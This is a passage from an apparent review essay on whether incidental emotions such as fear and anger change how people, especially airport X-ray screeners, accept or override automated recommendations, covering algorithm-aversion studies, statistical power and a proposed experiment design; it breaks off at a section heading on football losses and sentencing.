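The students in the 1987 experiment stopped early even though they had no deadline, so time pressure can't fully explain the effect. Intense stress would also have to make people less willing to keep looking. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann proposed something similar in 1977. In their conflict model, people search most carefully under moderate stress and less carefully when stress is low or high.

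Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested this model with questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. Of four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives the executives considered rose and then fell with stress as predicted, and the relationship was weak (p < 0.08). Two other measures simply rose with stress. The survey gives the model little support, but it is also a poor test of how a frightened screener would behave, because the stress came from the decision itself, and a large investment may cause both more worry and more careful study.

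A better test would induce mild fear in some participants and intense fear in others, vary how long they had for each bag, and record what they opened. The 1987 experiment and Gong's own experiments on mood let people work at their own pace and didn't compare mild and intense forms of the same emotion.

### Where people look when they choose between gambles

Gong used an eye tracker to record where people looked while choosing between gambles. One gamble offered a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $200. Its expected value, the average result over many plays, was 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200, or $70, compared with only $4 for the alternative. Someone calculating expected values has to look back and forth between each sum and its probability, while someone using a shortcut, such as choosing the gamble with the larger prize, only has to compare the two prizes. Eye movements can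 therefore suggest which method a person is using, even when both methods lead to the same choice.

In the first experiment, participants watched a happy clip from *The Muppet Show* or a sad one from *Schindler's List*, then made 28 choices. A separate group saw no clip and learned how to calculate expected values. Gong analysed results from 57 people.

| | Happy (21 people) | Sad (22 people) | Taught to calculate (14 people) |
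|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of gaze per problem | 30.8 | 28.2 | 47.4 |
| Share of shifts between a sum and its probability | 41% | 43% | 59% |
| Share of shifts between matching figures in the two gambles | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| Choices of the gamble with the higher expected value (out of 28) | 19.5 | 19.4 | 23.1 |

The eye tracker clearly picked up differences in method. People who had learned to calculate looked around more and made more of the gaze shifts that calculation requires. Among the happy and sad participants, those who made a larger share of these shifts chose the better gamble more often (r = 0.37), while those who mostly compared matching figures chose it less often (r = −0.49). However, the happy and sad groups barely differed from each other.

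This result fits poorly with the certainty theory, although Gong did not set out to test it. Researchers usually class sadness as an uncertain emotion and happiness as a certain one, so the theory predicts that sad people will search more thoroughly than happy people. Theories based only on how pleasant a mood is often make the same prediction, on the grounds that sadness encourages analysis and happiness encourages shortcuts, and the experiment does not support them either.

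With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more. The sad group's share of shifts between a sum and its probability was 1.9 percentage points higher than the happy group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher. The group that had learned to calculate was 17.1 points above the average of the two mood groups, so any difference between happy and sad people was probably less than half that size.

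Gong suggests that both clips may have reduced people's mental capacity, which would explain why both mood groups seemed less thorough than the third group. But the third group had just seen a worked example of the calculation, which alone could explain the gap. A fourth group with neither a clip nor any instruction would have helped separate the two explanations.

The second experiment compared sadness with a neutral mood. Gong analysed the results of 58 people, half of whom had read a news story about a suicide on a family farm and half a story about the health benefits of a local park. They then made 16 choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. Mood again had no significant effect on how often people chose the option with the higher expected value (p = 0.62), or on the overall pattern of gaze shifts. In problems with a guaranteed gain, sad people made more comparisons between matching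 figures (12% of shifts against 10%, p = 0.04). That would suggest that they calculated less, but it was the only significant result in eight such tests and may be due to chance.

Gong also tested whether sadness draws attention to losses. Sad participants looked at a gamble's possible loss for longer when the alternative was a certain loss than when it was a certain gain (19.1 seconds against 15.8), which Gong takes as partial support. But the neutral group's looking time rose more, from 19.4 to 24.3 seconds, so the averages are weak evidence that sadness caused the shift.

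Two features of the experiments may have hidden an effect of mood. The difference in sadness between the groups had shrunk by the end of the second experiment, whereas fear for a child in hospital may last a whole shift. About 69% of participants had taken a statistics course, so many may have calculated out of habit. This makes them more like trained screeners, whose routine might also keep a passing emotion from affecting how carefully they check.

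The task differed from screening in two ways. Every figure was already on the screen, so looking at one more took almost no effort, whereas a screener who wants a second view may have to hold up the belt. Gong's participants also had no recommendation to fall back on. A screener can accept the aid's answer, which makes it more tempting to stop looking early. Emotion might therefore affect checking more in a screening lane than in these experiments. Neither experiment induced fear or anger, so neither directly tests how a frightened screener would behave.

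### Arousal and advice from an AI

In *Human Emotions in AI Explanations* (2024), Thommes, Lammert and colleagues had participants choose between lotteries with advice from an AI system called Floka, and varied the explanation that came with the advice. Participants with high arousal took more of the advice when it came with a short explanation, or one that referred to emotions, than when it came with no explanation. How pleasant or unpleasant participants felt had no consistent effect. The study is also part of Lammert's dissertation, *Human Factors in XAI* (2025).

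The result fits the idea that arousal takes up mental capacity. An aroused person may have little capacity to work through the odds but can still take in a short reason, and may accept it instead of checking the advice. But arousal might also make people read an explanation more attentively and accept the advice because the reason convinced them. These possibilities can't be distinguished by how much advice people took. Lotteries are also a poor test of over-reliance.

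The study also doesn't show that arousal caused the difference. Thommes and colleagues measured arousal and divided participants at the median, so two people with almost the same score could end up in different groups. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, the aroused group may have been more excitable in general or more interested in the AI, and in the second case part of their arousal would be integral to the task. The researchers did vary the explanations, so the study is better evidence that explanations affect aroused people than that arousal affects the use of advice.

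An X-ray experiment could test whether a short explanation replaces checking. Participants would have a frightening or neutral experience, then see the aid's all-clears, some right and some wrong. The aid might add a phrase such as "no dense metal" to some of each. If frightened participants relied on the phrase instead of looking at the image, it would lead them to accept more all-clears, both right and wrong. If they used it to guide their search, they would accept more of the right ones but still catch the wrong ones. Tracking where they looked would help confirm which they had done.

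## The view that the effect is small or absent

Incidental emotion may make little or no difference to what supervisors do. If so, the screener whose child is in hospital will accept and override about as many recommendations as on any other day, and the same mistakes will get through. The best evidence for this view is a 2026 experiment that found no significant relationship between five emotions and people's use of an X-ray aid. The strength of such evidence depends largely on the number of participants, and several experiments on emotion and advice have been too small to rule out much.

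### Five emotions and an X-ray aid

In the doctoral dissertation *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, Lei Shirase studied whether happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear changed how much people trusted an X-ray screening aid, how much they relied on it, and how resilient they were to its errors. Shirase successfully induced some of the emotions, but found no significant relationship between emotion and either trust or reliance, and reports no effect on resilience.

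This study is close to the screener's case, because the adviser was a machine and the task was X-ray screening. The emotions were also well chosen. If self-doubt matters, fear and anger should have had opposite effects on reliance, and if mood affects trust, happiness and sadness should have too. Stephanie Merritt, whose 2011 experiment is the main support for the mood view, supervised the dissertation, so the result did not come from a laboratory with a stake in finding no effect.

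In supplementary analyses, Shirase found that propensity to trust, a person's general and fairly stable tendency to be trusting, did strongly predict how much people trusted the aid at the start. A sceptic would say that the screener's use of the aid depends mainly on what kind of person they are, and hardly at all on the telephone call.

That claim goes further than the finding supports. Propensity to trust predicted initial trust, which is not the same as reliance, and the link may partly reflect a tendency to give generous answers on questionnaires. Even if personality strongly affects how people differ from one another, emotion could still change how a given person responds.

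### Why a small effect would be unsurprising

Fear can change a decision only if the decision was already close, as in the earlier threshold example. If one bag in ten is a close call and fear changes the decision on a fifth of those, it changes only 2% of all decisions. Some of these changes may also go in opposite directions, since the other views differ on what fear does.

The evidence for some of those views is also weaker than it first seemed. The anxiety experiments' co-authors cannot reproduce the results, and the predicted link between fear and a preference for safer options failed to replicate.

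People's opinions of the machine itself seem to matter. In a simulated airport screening task with 253 undergraduates, Drzakowski found that trust in an automatic screener and feelings towards it had significant effects on whether people used it and whether they monitored it for errors. Those feelings were about the screener itself rather than something unrelated. Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, surveyed 345 people who had used such systems. Those who thought a system reliable, responsive and useful trusted it more, and trust strongly predicted how much they intended to rely on it. But Rehman measured intentions rather than decisions and did not measure unrelated emotions, so the survey cannot show that such emotions matter less than opinions of the system.

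Some evidence contradicts this view. *Effects of Human Emotions, Robot Reliability, and Team Hierarchy on Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a dissertation at Virginia Tech, describes three experiments in which people wrote for 12 minutes about something that had made them angry or happy, then solved puzzles in an escape room with a robot called Pepper. In the first experiment, happy participants found the robot more likeable and felt safer with it, but angry participants complied with it more. In the second, happy participants trusted it more.

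The result for compliance contradicts both the view that the effect is small or absent and the prediction that anger makes people resist advice. However, the dissertation's summary reports this result for only the first of the three experiments. In the other two, the reported differences in compliance came from the robot's reliability and from whether the person or the robot was in charge. The researcher also measured many outcomes, including trust, workload, likeability and performance, so chance could easily have produced a few significant differences.

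### An induction that failed

In *Age, Anger, and Gratitude* (Leon, Weidemann and Bailey, 2025), nothing indicated whether the advice came from a person or a machine, so the further support it appears to give the sceptic may not extend to automated recommendations. The study analysed answers from 132 Australians recruited online (42 young, 48 middle-aged and 42 older adults). Participants estimated the number of coins in 12 jars, then wrote about a time when someone had made them angry or grateful, or about a normal weekday. Afterwards they saw the same jars again, with advice that was always within 5% of the true number.

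The writing seems not to have produced the intended emotions. On a five-point scale, the anger group's ratings of anger were 0.32 points lower than the control group's, and the gratitude group's ratings of gratitude were 0.37 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Leon and colleagues concluded that they could not test their predictions about anger and gratitude.

Comparing the groups' use of advice anyway would be like judging a drug by a trial in which nobody swallowed the pills.

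It is also unclear when the induction failed, because participants rated their emotions before the writing and then not until after the whole round of advice. They may never have become angry or grateful, or the feeling may have worn off while they looked at the jars. Recalling an event from one's own life can work. In *The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity*, which also used this method, gratitude ratings rose from 2.41 to 4.05 straight afterwards. Leon and colleagues suspect that people taking part at home were distracted, whereas earlier studies took place in laboratories.

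They also examined the moods participants happened to be in. People in better moods thought the advice was more accurate, and people who thought it was more accurate used it more, but mood did not correlate significantly with use of the advice. This is a fairer test of whether mood matters, but not a strong one, because a study of 132 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.24 and will often miss a smaller one.

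### What a null result can exclude

Suppose that calm screeners override 30% of recommendations and that fear raises this to 35%. If each person makes only one decision, an experiment needs the following number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected.

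Collecting more decisions from each person helps, but people are consistent, so a second decision from the same person adds less information than one from somebody new. The intraclass correlation measures this consistency as the share of the variation in decisions that comes from stable differences between people. If it is 0.2 and each person makes 40 decisions, the 1,370 decisions needed in each group must be multiplied by 1 + 39 × 0.2, or 8.8. The experiment then needs 1,370 × 8.8 / 40, or about 300 people in each group. Even an unlimited number of decisions from each person would reduce this only to about 275.

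A correlation of 0.2 implies that individual override rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so a five-point effect of fear is hard to detect. If propensity to trust explained a quarter of the stable differences between people, an experimenter who measured it beforehand and adjusted for it would need only about 235 people in each group to detect the effect.

The table shows the smallest rise from 30% that groups of various sizes have an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes equal groups, an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and 40 decisions per person. This overstates the sensitivity of the driving study, in which each student received only six requests, and of the study by Leon and colleagues, who collected 12 estimates and did not measure overrides.

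| Experiment | People | People per emotion | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zieger and colleagues (driving) | 48 | 16 | 22 points |
| Escape room, first experiment | 46 | 23 | 19 points |
| Escape room, third experiment | 52 | 26 | 17 points |
| Escape room, second experiment | 86 | 43 | 14 points |
| Leon and colleagues (coins in jars) | 132 | 44 | 13 points |
| Size needed for a five-point rise | 600 | 300 | 5 points |

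Many experiments that did not induce emotions would also have been too small to reliably detect a small effect. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people each searched 200 X-ray images for weapons. If half of them had been frightened, the experiment could have reliably detected only a rise of about eight points or more.

Small samples also cast doubt on positive results. With 23 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 12 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were five points, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it to more than twice its true size. This problem applies to the finding that angry participants complied more with Pepper.

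To support the claim that emotion has no important effect, a sceptic needs a confidence interval, which gives the range of effects compatible with the data. The abstract of *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* gives neither an interval nor a sample size. With 50 people per emotion, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups with identical override rates would run from about −8 to +8 percentage points. With 300 per emotion, it would run from −3.4 to +3.4, which would exclude a five-point effect. Whether five points is small is a separate question, since an effect of that size would change 50 decisions a week for a screener who handles 1,000 bags.

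A null result can also arise because participants relied little on the adviser to begin with. In the X-ray experiment with two advisers, Merritt and colleagues found that many people made little use of either one. When reliance is already that low, an emotion can't reduce it much further.

*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) studied risky choice rather than responses to advice, but it shows what a larger test looks like. The online experiment had 7,000 people, a detailed plan made in advance and real money at stake. Five groups watched film clips meant to produce different emotions, and a sixth did the risk task without a clip. If the groups were equal, each would have nearly 1,200 people, over 25 times as many as in any experiment in the table.

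### Do the emotions last long enough?

Defenders of an effect can reply that participants may no longer feel the emotion by the time they make most of their decisions. There is good evidence for this. Kuijsters, Redi and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*, used film clips and pictures to make 15 people anxious and another 15 sad, then asked them every two minutes how they felt. After a chase scene from *The Silence of the Lambs*, people's feelings were significantly less pleasant than before for at least six minutes. After two minutes, their arousal no longer differed significantly from its starting level, although the fitted curve suggests that about a third of the increase remained. A longer scene from *The Deer Hunter* still affected pleasantness at eight minutes.

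Screening 40 images at ten seconds each takes nearly seven minutes. Based on the curve for the chase scene, unpleasantness over that time would average about 55% of its initial strength. If the effect on overrides faded at the same rate, an initial rise of five points would average less than three, and an experiment would need nearly 1,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small.

A longer mood induction does not necessarily make the emotion last. In *Duration of mood effects following a Japanese version of the mood induction task*, Monno, Nawa and Yamagishi (2024) had students spend at least 12 minutes reading 60 sentences while listening to music or other sounds and recalling matching memories. In the group given negative sentences, sadness rose by 12 points on a 100-point scale. After a set of puzzles that took 19 minutes on average, sadness was less than one point above its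 starting level, though happiness was still about eight points below its own. Mood had no significant effect on mistakes in the puzzles.

Monno and colleagues also found that a condition intended to be neutral, with music by Holst, lowered happiness by 23 points, compared with 17 in the negative condition. An experimenter who used the Holst music as a baseline might find no effect of sadness even before the mood had faded.

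The task itself can also change people's feelings. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people judged moral dilemmas after seeing recommendations. Their positive feelings fell and their negative feelings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether the recommendation came from a person or an AI. These changes could obscure the difference between a group that arrived happy and one that arrived sad.

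So the reply that the emotion fades is well supported, and it weakens any null result from a long task in which the emotion was induced only once, at the start. If fading is the explanation, the effect should be largest in the first few decisions and then shrink, and it should last longer if the experimenter keeps playing the music during the task. If frightened people treat the aid no differently even in the first minute, fading cannot explain the null result.

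### Are laboratory emotions too mild?

A parent's fear for a child in hospital is far stronger than any emotion a film clip produces. On average, the angry students in the driving simulator rated their anger below the middle of the scale, and the chase scene lowered pleasantness ratings by only about two points on a nine-point scale.

Laboratory emotions are mild, but this does not show that stronger ones would change whether people override recommendations. If strength matters, the participants whose emotions change most should also change their decisions most. Masters and colleagues found no such pattern for fear in their lottery experiment, and they argue that their results cast doubt on some claimed links between specific emotions and risk taking. Their participants received no advice, so stronger fear might still affect the use of an aid. At present, though, the argument that laboratory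 emotions are too mild mostly protects the hypothesis, because anyone can repeat it after a null result and experimenters are not allowed to terrify people to test it.

Researchers could test for the effect using moods that arise in everyday life. Monno and colleagues suggest tracking people's moods and inviting them to the laboratory when they report the mood the experiment requires. Researchers could then test the same screener on a very bad day and on an ordinary one. Stable differences between people would matter much less, so the experiment would need fewer participants. But moods would not be randomly assigned, and a bad day may also bring poor sleep, which could itself affect the screener's decisions.

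### Can opposite effects cancel out?

A null result for overall reliance does not rule out two opposite effects that cancel out. For example, fear might make a screener override more all-clears and fewer alarms, leaving the overall override rate unchanged.

The arithmetic is sound, but no experiment with an automated aid has shown this pattern, so for now this reply is also more a defense of the hypothesis than evidence for it. Unlike the reply about mild emotions, it is easy to test, because researchers only have to count overrides of alarms and all-clears separately, which they could do with data they already have.

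Such a test may not need a larger sample. Suppose that each person receives 20 all-clears and 20 alarms, and that fear raises the override rate for all-clears by five percentage points and lowers the rate for alarms by five. The gap between the two rates would then shift by ten points. If people who override many alarms also override many all-clears, the experiment could detect this shift with fewer than 30 people in each group. If people who override many alarms override few all-clears, because some people are keener to search than others, it would need up to about 290 in each group.

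Self-doubt and distrust should each change responses to alarms and all-clears in the same direction, so neither effect would cancel out when those responses are averaged. Cancellation also cannot explain why Shirase found no relationship between emotion and trust in the aid, which is the relationship the mood view most depends on.

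## Where the views part, and whether a machine is treated like a human adviser

Counting overrides of alarms and all-clears separately can also help to tell the five views apart, especially if right and wrong recommendations are also counted separately. Suppose the screener whose child is in hospital checks four bags, two of which hold a weapon. The aid gives a correct alarm for one of these and a false all-clear for the other. It gives a correct all-clear for one of the two harmless bags and a false alarm for the other.

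The table shows whether fear should raise or lower the chance that the screener accepts each recommendation. Checking has three rows because researchers disagree about whether fear makes people check more or less, and a screener who checks less may either accept recommendations unchecked or go by a hunch.

| What fear does | Correct alarm | False alarm | Correct all-clear | False all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
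| Lowers confidence in one's own judgement | up | up | up | up |
| Lowers trust in the aid | down | down | down | down |
| Makes the danger seem greater | up | up | down | down |
| Leads to closer checking | up | down | up | down |
| Cuts checking short; screener accepts the rest | up | up | up | up |
| Cuts checking short; screener goes by a hunch | down | up | down | up |
| Makes little or no difference | same | same | same | same |

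Self-doubt and a greater sense of danger would both lead people to accept more alarms, so these two views differ only over all-clears. Distrust and a greater sense of danger would both lead people to accept fewer all-clears, so these two differ only over alarms. The disagreement matters most for a false all-clear, because accepting one lets a weapon through. Self-doubt and skipped checks would make that mistake more likely, while distrust, a greater sense of danger and closer checking would make it less likely.

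Self-doubt has the same row in the table as skipping checks and then accepting the recommendation, so only a record of how the screener examined the image could distinguish the two.

Some of these differences would be hard to see on the job. A screener who already accepts 98% of correct alarms can hardly accept more of them. Because almost every bag at an airport is harmless, most recommendations from a reasonably accurate aid are correct all-clears. The override rate for an ordinary shift therefore mostly reflects how screeners respond to correct all-clears, where distrust and a sense of danger have the same effect.

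Anger should lower acceptance in all four columns, both by making screeners surer of their own judgment and, through mood, by making them trust the aid less. On the risk view, anger makes bad events seem less likely, so screeners should accept fewer alarms but more all-clears. The large replication, however, found no sign that anger changes perceived risk in this way. If anger makes screeners more certain, and so less likely to check, they should accept more wrong recommendations. An experiment on anger alone could not separate the effects of self-confidence and mood. Comparing anger with fear could, because the two emotions should have opposite effects if self-confidence matters most and similar effects if mood does.

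### What a comparison of advisers can establish

The predictions based on self-doubt come from experiments with human advisers. They apply to the screener only if anxiety also makes people rely on a machine. Most researchers comparing human and machine advice have instead studied whether people, on average, give more weight to one than the other.

Suppose that calm people give a person's advice a weight of 0.35 and a machine's a weight of 0.50, and that anxiety adds 0.15 to both. People would treat the two advisers differently, but anxiety would have the same effect on both. Now suppose that calm people give both a weight of 0.35, but anxiety raises only the weight of the person's advice. Any study that didn't induce anxiety would find no difference in how people treat the two advisers, even though the effect of anxiety doesn't carry over to the machine. Studies of average preference are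 still useful, mainly because some of them measured why people used the advice.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that are the best-known evidence that people treat machines differently. In the first, 361 participants and a statistical model used the same application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

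The model would have earned participants more ($1.78 on average, against $1.38). But those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The researchers found the same pattern in a task where people's errors were about twice as large as the model's, and again when 354 participants chose between the model and another person. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among participants who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own mistakes hardly changed participants' confidence in themselves.

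The participants made one choice in advance for all ten forecasts, which is more like deciding whether to switch an aid off than whether to override it. They also learned the true result every time. A screener learns of a false alarm when the search turns up nothing, but seldom learns that a cleared bag held a weapon. This kind of aversion might therefore lower trust in alarms more than trust in all-clears.

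Dietvorst and colleagues also provide the closest support for the idea that self-doubt makes people use a machine more. In their second study, all 206 participants saw both sets of results. Some could earn money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others faced a stricter rule. The looser rule made people more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67) but not significantly more confident in the model (2.84 against 2.73), and they chose the model less often. Confidence in their own forecasts, but not in the model, statistically accounted for the difference in how often they chose it.

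If self-confidence makes people use a machine less, lowering it might have the opposite effect. But participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have given ratings that justified their choice. Across the studies, most people who were as confident in the model as in the human forecaster, whether themselves or another person, chose the human's forecasts. Anxiety might therefore have to lower people's self-confidence well below their confidence in the machine before many of them switched to it.

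### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only its supposed source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, much as in the experiments on anxiety. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when people thought an algorithm had produced the advice and 0.30 when they thought it was the average of other people's guesses. This 0.15 difference is as large as the one between anxious and neutral participants in the second anxiety experiment.

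People also preferred algorithms when forecasting song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When the team asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's results preferred the model or were indifferent. A new screener might therefore rely on the aid more than on a colleague at first, then lose faith in it faster as mistakes come to light.

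In another of Logg's experiments, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% preferred the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. If anxiety makes people less drawn to their own answers, it could narrow that gap.

However, the first experiment counts against this. People who were less confident in their first guess did not give the advice significantly more weight (p = 0.37). They rated their confidence before seeing the advice, so they could not have been justifying a decision to follow it. With 202 people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 but could have missed a smaller one. Differences in confidence between people may also have different effects from a drop in confidence after bad news. So it is uncertain whether self-doubt makes people use a machine's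 advice, let alone whether anxiety causes the self-doubt.

Professionals may respond differently. In the last experiment, 70 people who worked in national security gave less weight to advice than 301 members of the public did, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. If trained screeners are similar, an anxious screener might accept more advice than usual and still rely on the aid less than a calm volunteer would.

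### What newer studies add

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than a person and the task did not call for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to an MIT Sloan summary, coders rated each study's task on both points, and people favour AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales.

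Judging a bag requires no personal treatment, so on this account the screener's preference depends on whether the aid seems more capable than a colleague. But the coders' impressions may not match what participants believed. The preference for AI was also weaker in people's behaviour, which includes overrides, than in their attitudes.

Other meta-analyses find more resistance. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The preference varied with the task and with the name researchers gave the system. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated bystanders, who only rate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports that the deciders strongly preferred human advice. Both meta-analyses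 concern consumers, whose choices often depend on taste.

Researchers also disagree about robots. In Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, Valenzuela says that people respond most negatively to labels that suggest a physical body, such as "robot". But *AI aversion or appreciation?* found a stronger preference for AI when it was a tangible robot. Until this is settled, results from the driving simulator and the escape room, which both used robots, may not apply to an aid that appears only on a screen.

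Recent experiments give little reason to expect a general dislike of machine advice. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for human answers. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, gave 516 people an AI's recommendations and had them judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some also saw a second opinion, described as coming from either another person or another AI. With either description, the second opinion reduced over-reliance on the first AI but increased under-reliance. The content of the opinion mattered more than its stated source, though the main adviser was always an AI.

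People who are unsure may find machine advice especially hard to resist. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer. When no money was at stake, they declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Correct answers fell from 27% to 7%. This resembles the predicted effect of self-doubt, because people replaced their own uncertainty with the machine's mistake. But the experiment compared AI advice with no advice, so a person's advice might have had the same effect.

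### Which explanations need a person

The argument from self-doubt mostly doesn't depend on the adviser being human. It requires the screener to feel unsure, doubt their own reading of the image and believe that the adviser is competent. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which drew on more than 1,100 online workers, the belief that a source suited the task was a key factor in how receptive people were to its advice, whether human or AI. But anxious people might also want reassurance. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, suggest that people value human advisers partly for emotional support. If the wish for reassurance explained some of the effect in the anxiety experiments, a machine adviser would produce a weaker effect.

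The idea that anger and gratitude work through trust depends more on the adviser being a person. Gino and Schweitzer define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because of "positive expectations about another's behavior". A screener who is angry about an argument may expect a colleague to be careless or unkind, but an X-ray aid cannot be unkind. Trust in an adviser's ability applies more easily to machines, since a machine can be good or bad at its task. De Hooge and colleagues found that perceived ability accounted for their results. Some people may treat AI as more than a tool. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang analysed 287 results on whether people accept AI as a tool or as an agent that acts partly on its own. Anger might reduce trust more in a chatty assistant than in an X-ray aid that draws a box around a dark shape.

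The mood view applies to anything people can like or dislike, including a machine, and its main experiment used one. On the risk view, fear affects how a screener judges the bag rather than the adviser, so a frightened screener should want to search it whether a person or a machine gives the all-clear. A study by Pal and colleagues slightly supports the idea that the type of adviser doesn't matter. They gave 804 people contradictory investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert, and those more willing to take risks were more inclined to follow either one. But the study measured intentions, and following investment advice means taking a risk, unlike accepting an alarm.

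To check a recommendation, people need only an answer to fall back on. A supervisor who thinks a machine makes fewer mistakes than a colleague may still check it less. But advice from a machine does not seem to make the work feel easier than advice from a person. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, people judging moral dilemmas reported similar mental effort whether the recommendation came from a person or an AI.

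### Emotion and adviser in the same experiment

Only one experiment appears to have induced an emotion and compared human with machine advice. In an undergraduate project at the College of Wooster, Napora (2025) had participants estimate numbers of coins, recall an event in detail and rate their self-confidence. They then received advice from either a person or an AI presented as an owl called Sam, and estimated again. People gave more weight to Sam's advice than to a person's and trusted Sam more. The emotions had little effect on how much they used the advice.

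This is weak evidence against a large effect of emotion. Napora suggests that emotions may matter less than expected or that the experiment needed stronger triggers, and recommends trying videos or guided meditation next time. Recalling an event also failed to produce the intended emotions when Leon and colleagues tried it online. Because the AI had a name and a face, participants may have responded to the character rather than to the fact that it was a machine.

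The measure may also have hidden an effect, because Napora's version of the weight of advice ignores the direction of each revision. Someone who estimates 400 coins and is then advised that there are 600 gets a weight of 0.5 whether they revise to 500 or to 300. If anger had made some people move away from the advice, the formula would have counted them as using it.

A Chinese study, *谁更听信AI?* ("Who listens more to AI?"), uses nearly the same design. It gave 196 people advice from a human or an AI and compared those with anxious and avoidant attachment styles, which are lasting ways of relating to others. Researchers cannot assign attachment styles at random, so this comparison cannot show how temporary fear affects people's response to advice.

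### An experiment that could separate the views

A decisive experiment would vary the emotion, the adviser, and the direction and correctness of each recommendation. Participants would have a frightening, infuriating or neutral experience before seeing any bag, because the risk view implies that fear changes the first judgement. Half of each group would believe that the recommendations came from a machine, and the other half would believe that they came from people.

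The recommendations should be identical. Logg and colleagues did this without lying, by averaging many people's judgements and describing the result either as an algorithm's or as the group's. For yes-or-no decisions, a majority verdict could replace the average. The task could follow *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, in which participants looked at medical images with the advice "Fractured" or "Not fractured", labelled as coming from an AI or from other participants, and pressed one key to agree and another to disagree.

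Each person might receive 80 recommendations: 30 correct alarms, 10 false alarms, 30 correct all-clears and 10 false all-clears. The adviser would then be right 75% of the time. With equal numbers of all four, it would be right only half the time, and participants would have good reason to ignore it. In either design, half the bags would hold a weapon, unlike in real screening, so the results would be better evidence of which view is right than of how often real screeners make each mistake.

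To record whether participants search for evidence, the experimenters could add a second view of each bag that stays hidden until a participant opens it. When the recommendation was wrong, this view would show clear evidence against it. The computer would log who opened the view and for how long. For some bags, participants would estimate the chance of a weapon before seeing the advice. For the rest, they would see the image and the advice together, as in a real screening lane, because having to answer first might make them look more carefully. They would also rate their confidence in themselves and their trust in the adviser.

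These measurements could separate explanations that predict the same decisions. Frightened people might accept more alarms and more all-clears than calm people do. If they also felt less sure of themselves but opened the second view as often, self-doubt would be the better explanation. If they were just as confident but opened the second view less often, the better explanation would be that they skipped checks. If they instead accepted more alarms but fewer all-clears, their estimates of how likely a weapon was would show whether fear made a weapon seem more likely or only made missing one seem worse.

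Comparing human and machine advisers would test whether the older evidence applies to machines. If fear raised acceptance by the same amount for both, the argument from self-doubt would apply to machines too. If anger lowered acceptance of human advice but not of machine advice, it would probably be working by lowering trust in people's intentions. Halfway through, the experimenters could tell some participants which recommendations had been wrong, to see whether anxious people still rely on a machine after learning of its mistakes.

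An experiment would need about 600 people in each group to detect a five-point difference in fear's effect between human and machine advisers, twice as many as it would need to detect a five-point effect with one adviser. It would need far fewer people if each person saw both advisers, in separate blocks. But *AI aversion or appreciation?* found a stronger preference for AI in studies that showed each person only one adviser, so seeing both might change how people respond. The experimenters would also have to induce the emotion again before each block and check that people felt it.

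## What records from courts, lenders and control rooms show

Experiments use volunteers and mild, short-lived emotions. Workplace records could show how experienced people decide real cases after something has badly upset them. The records would need to include an emotional event unrelated to the cases, the automated recommendation in each case, and what the person decided. No published study appears to have all three. Economists have examined whether football results and the weather affect judges and loan officers, but did not record any automated recommendations. Studies of when judges and child-welfare workers override an algorithm have not measured unrelated emotions.

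### Football losses and juvenile sentences

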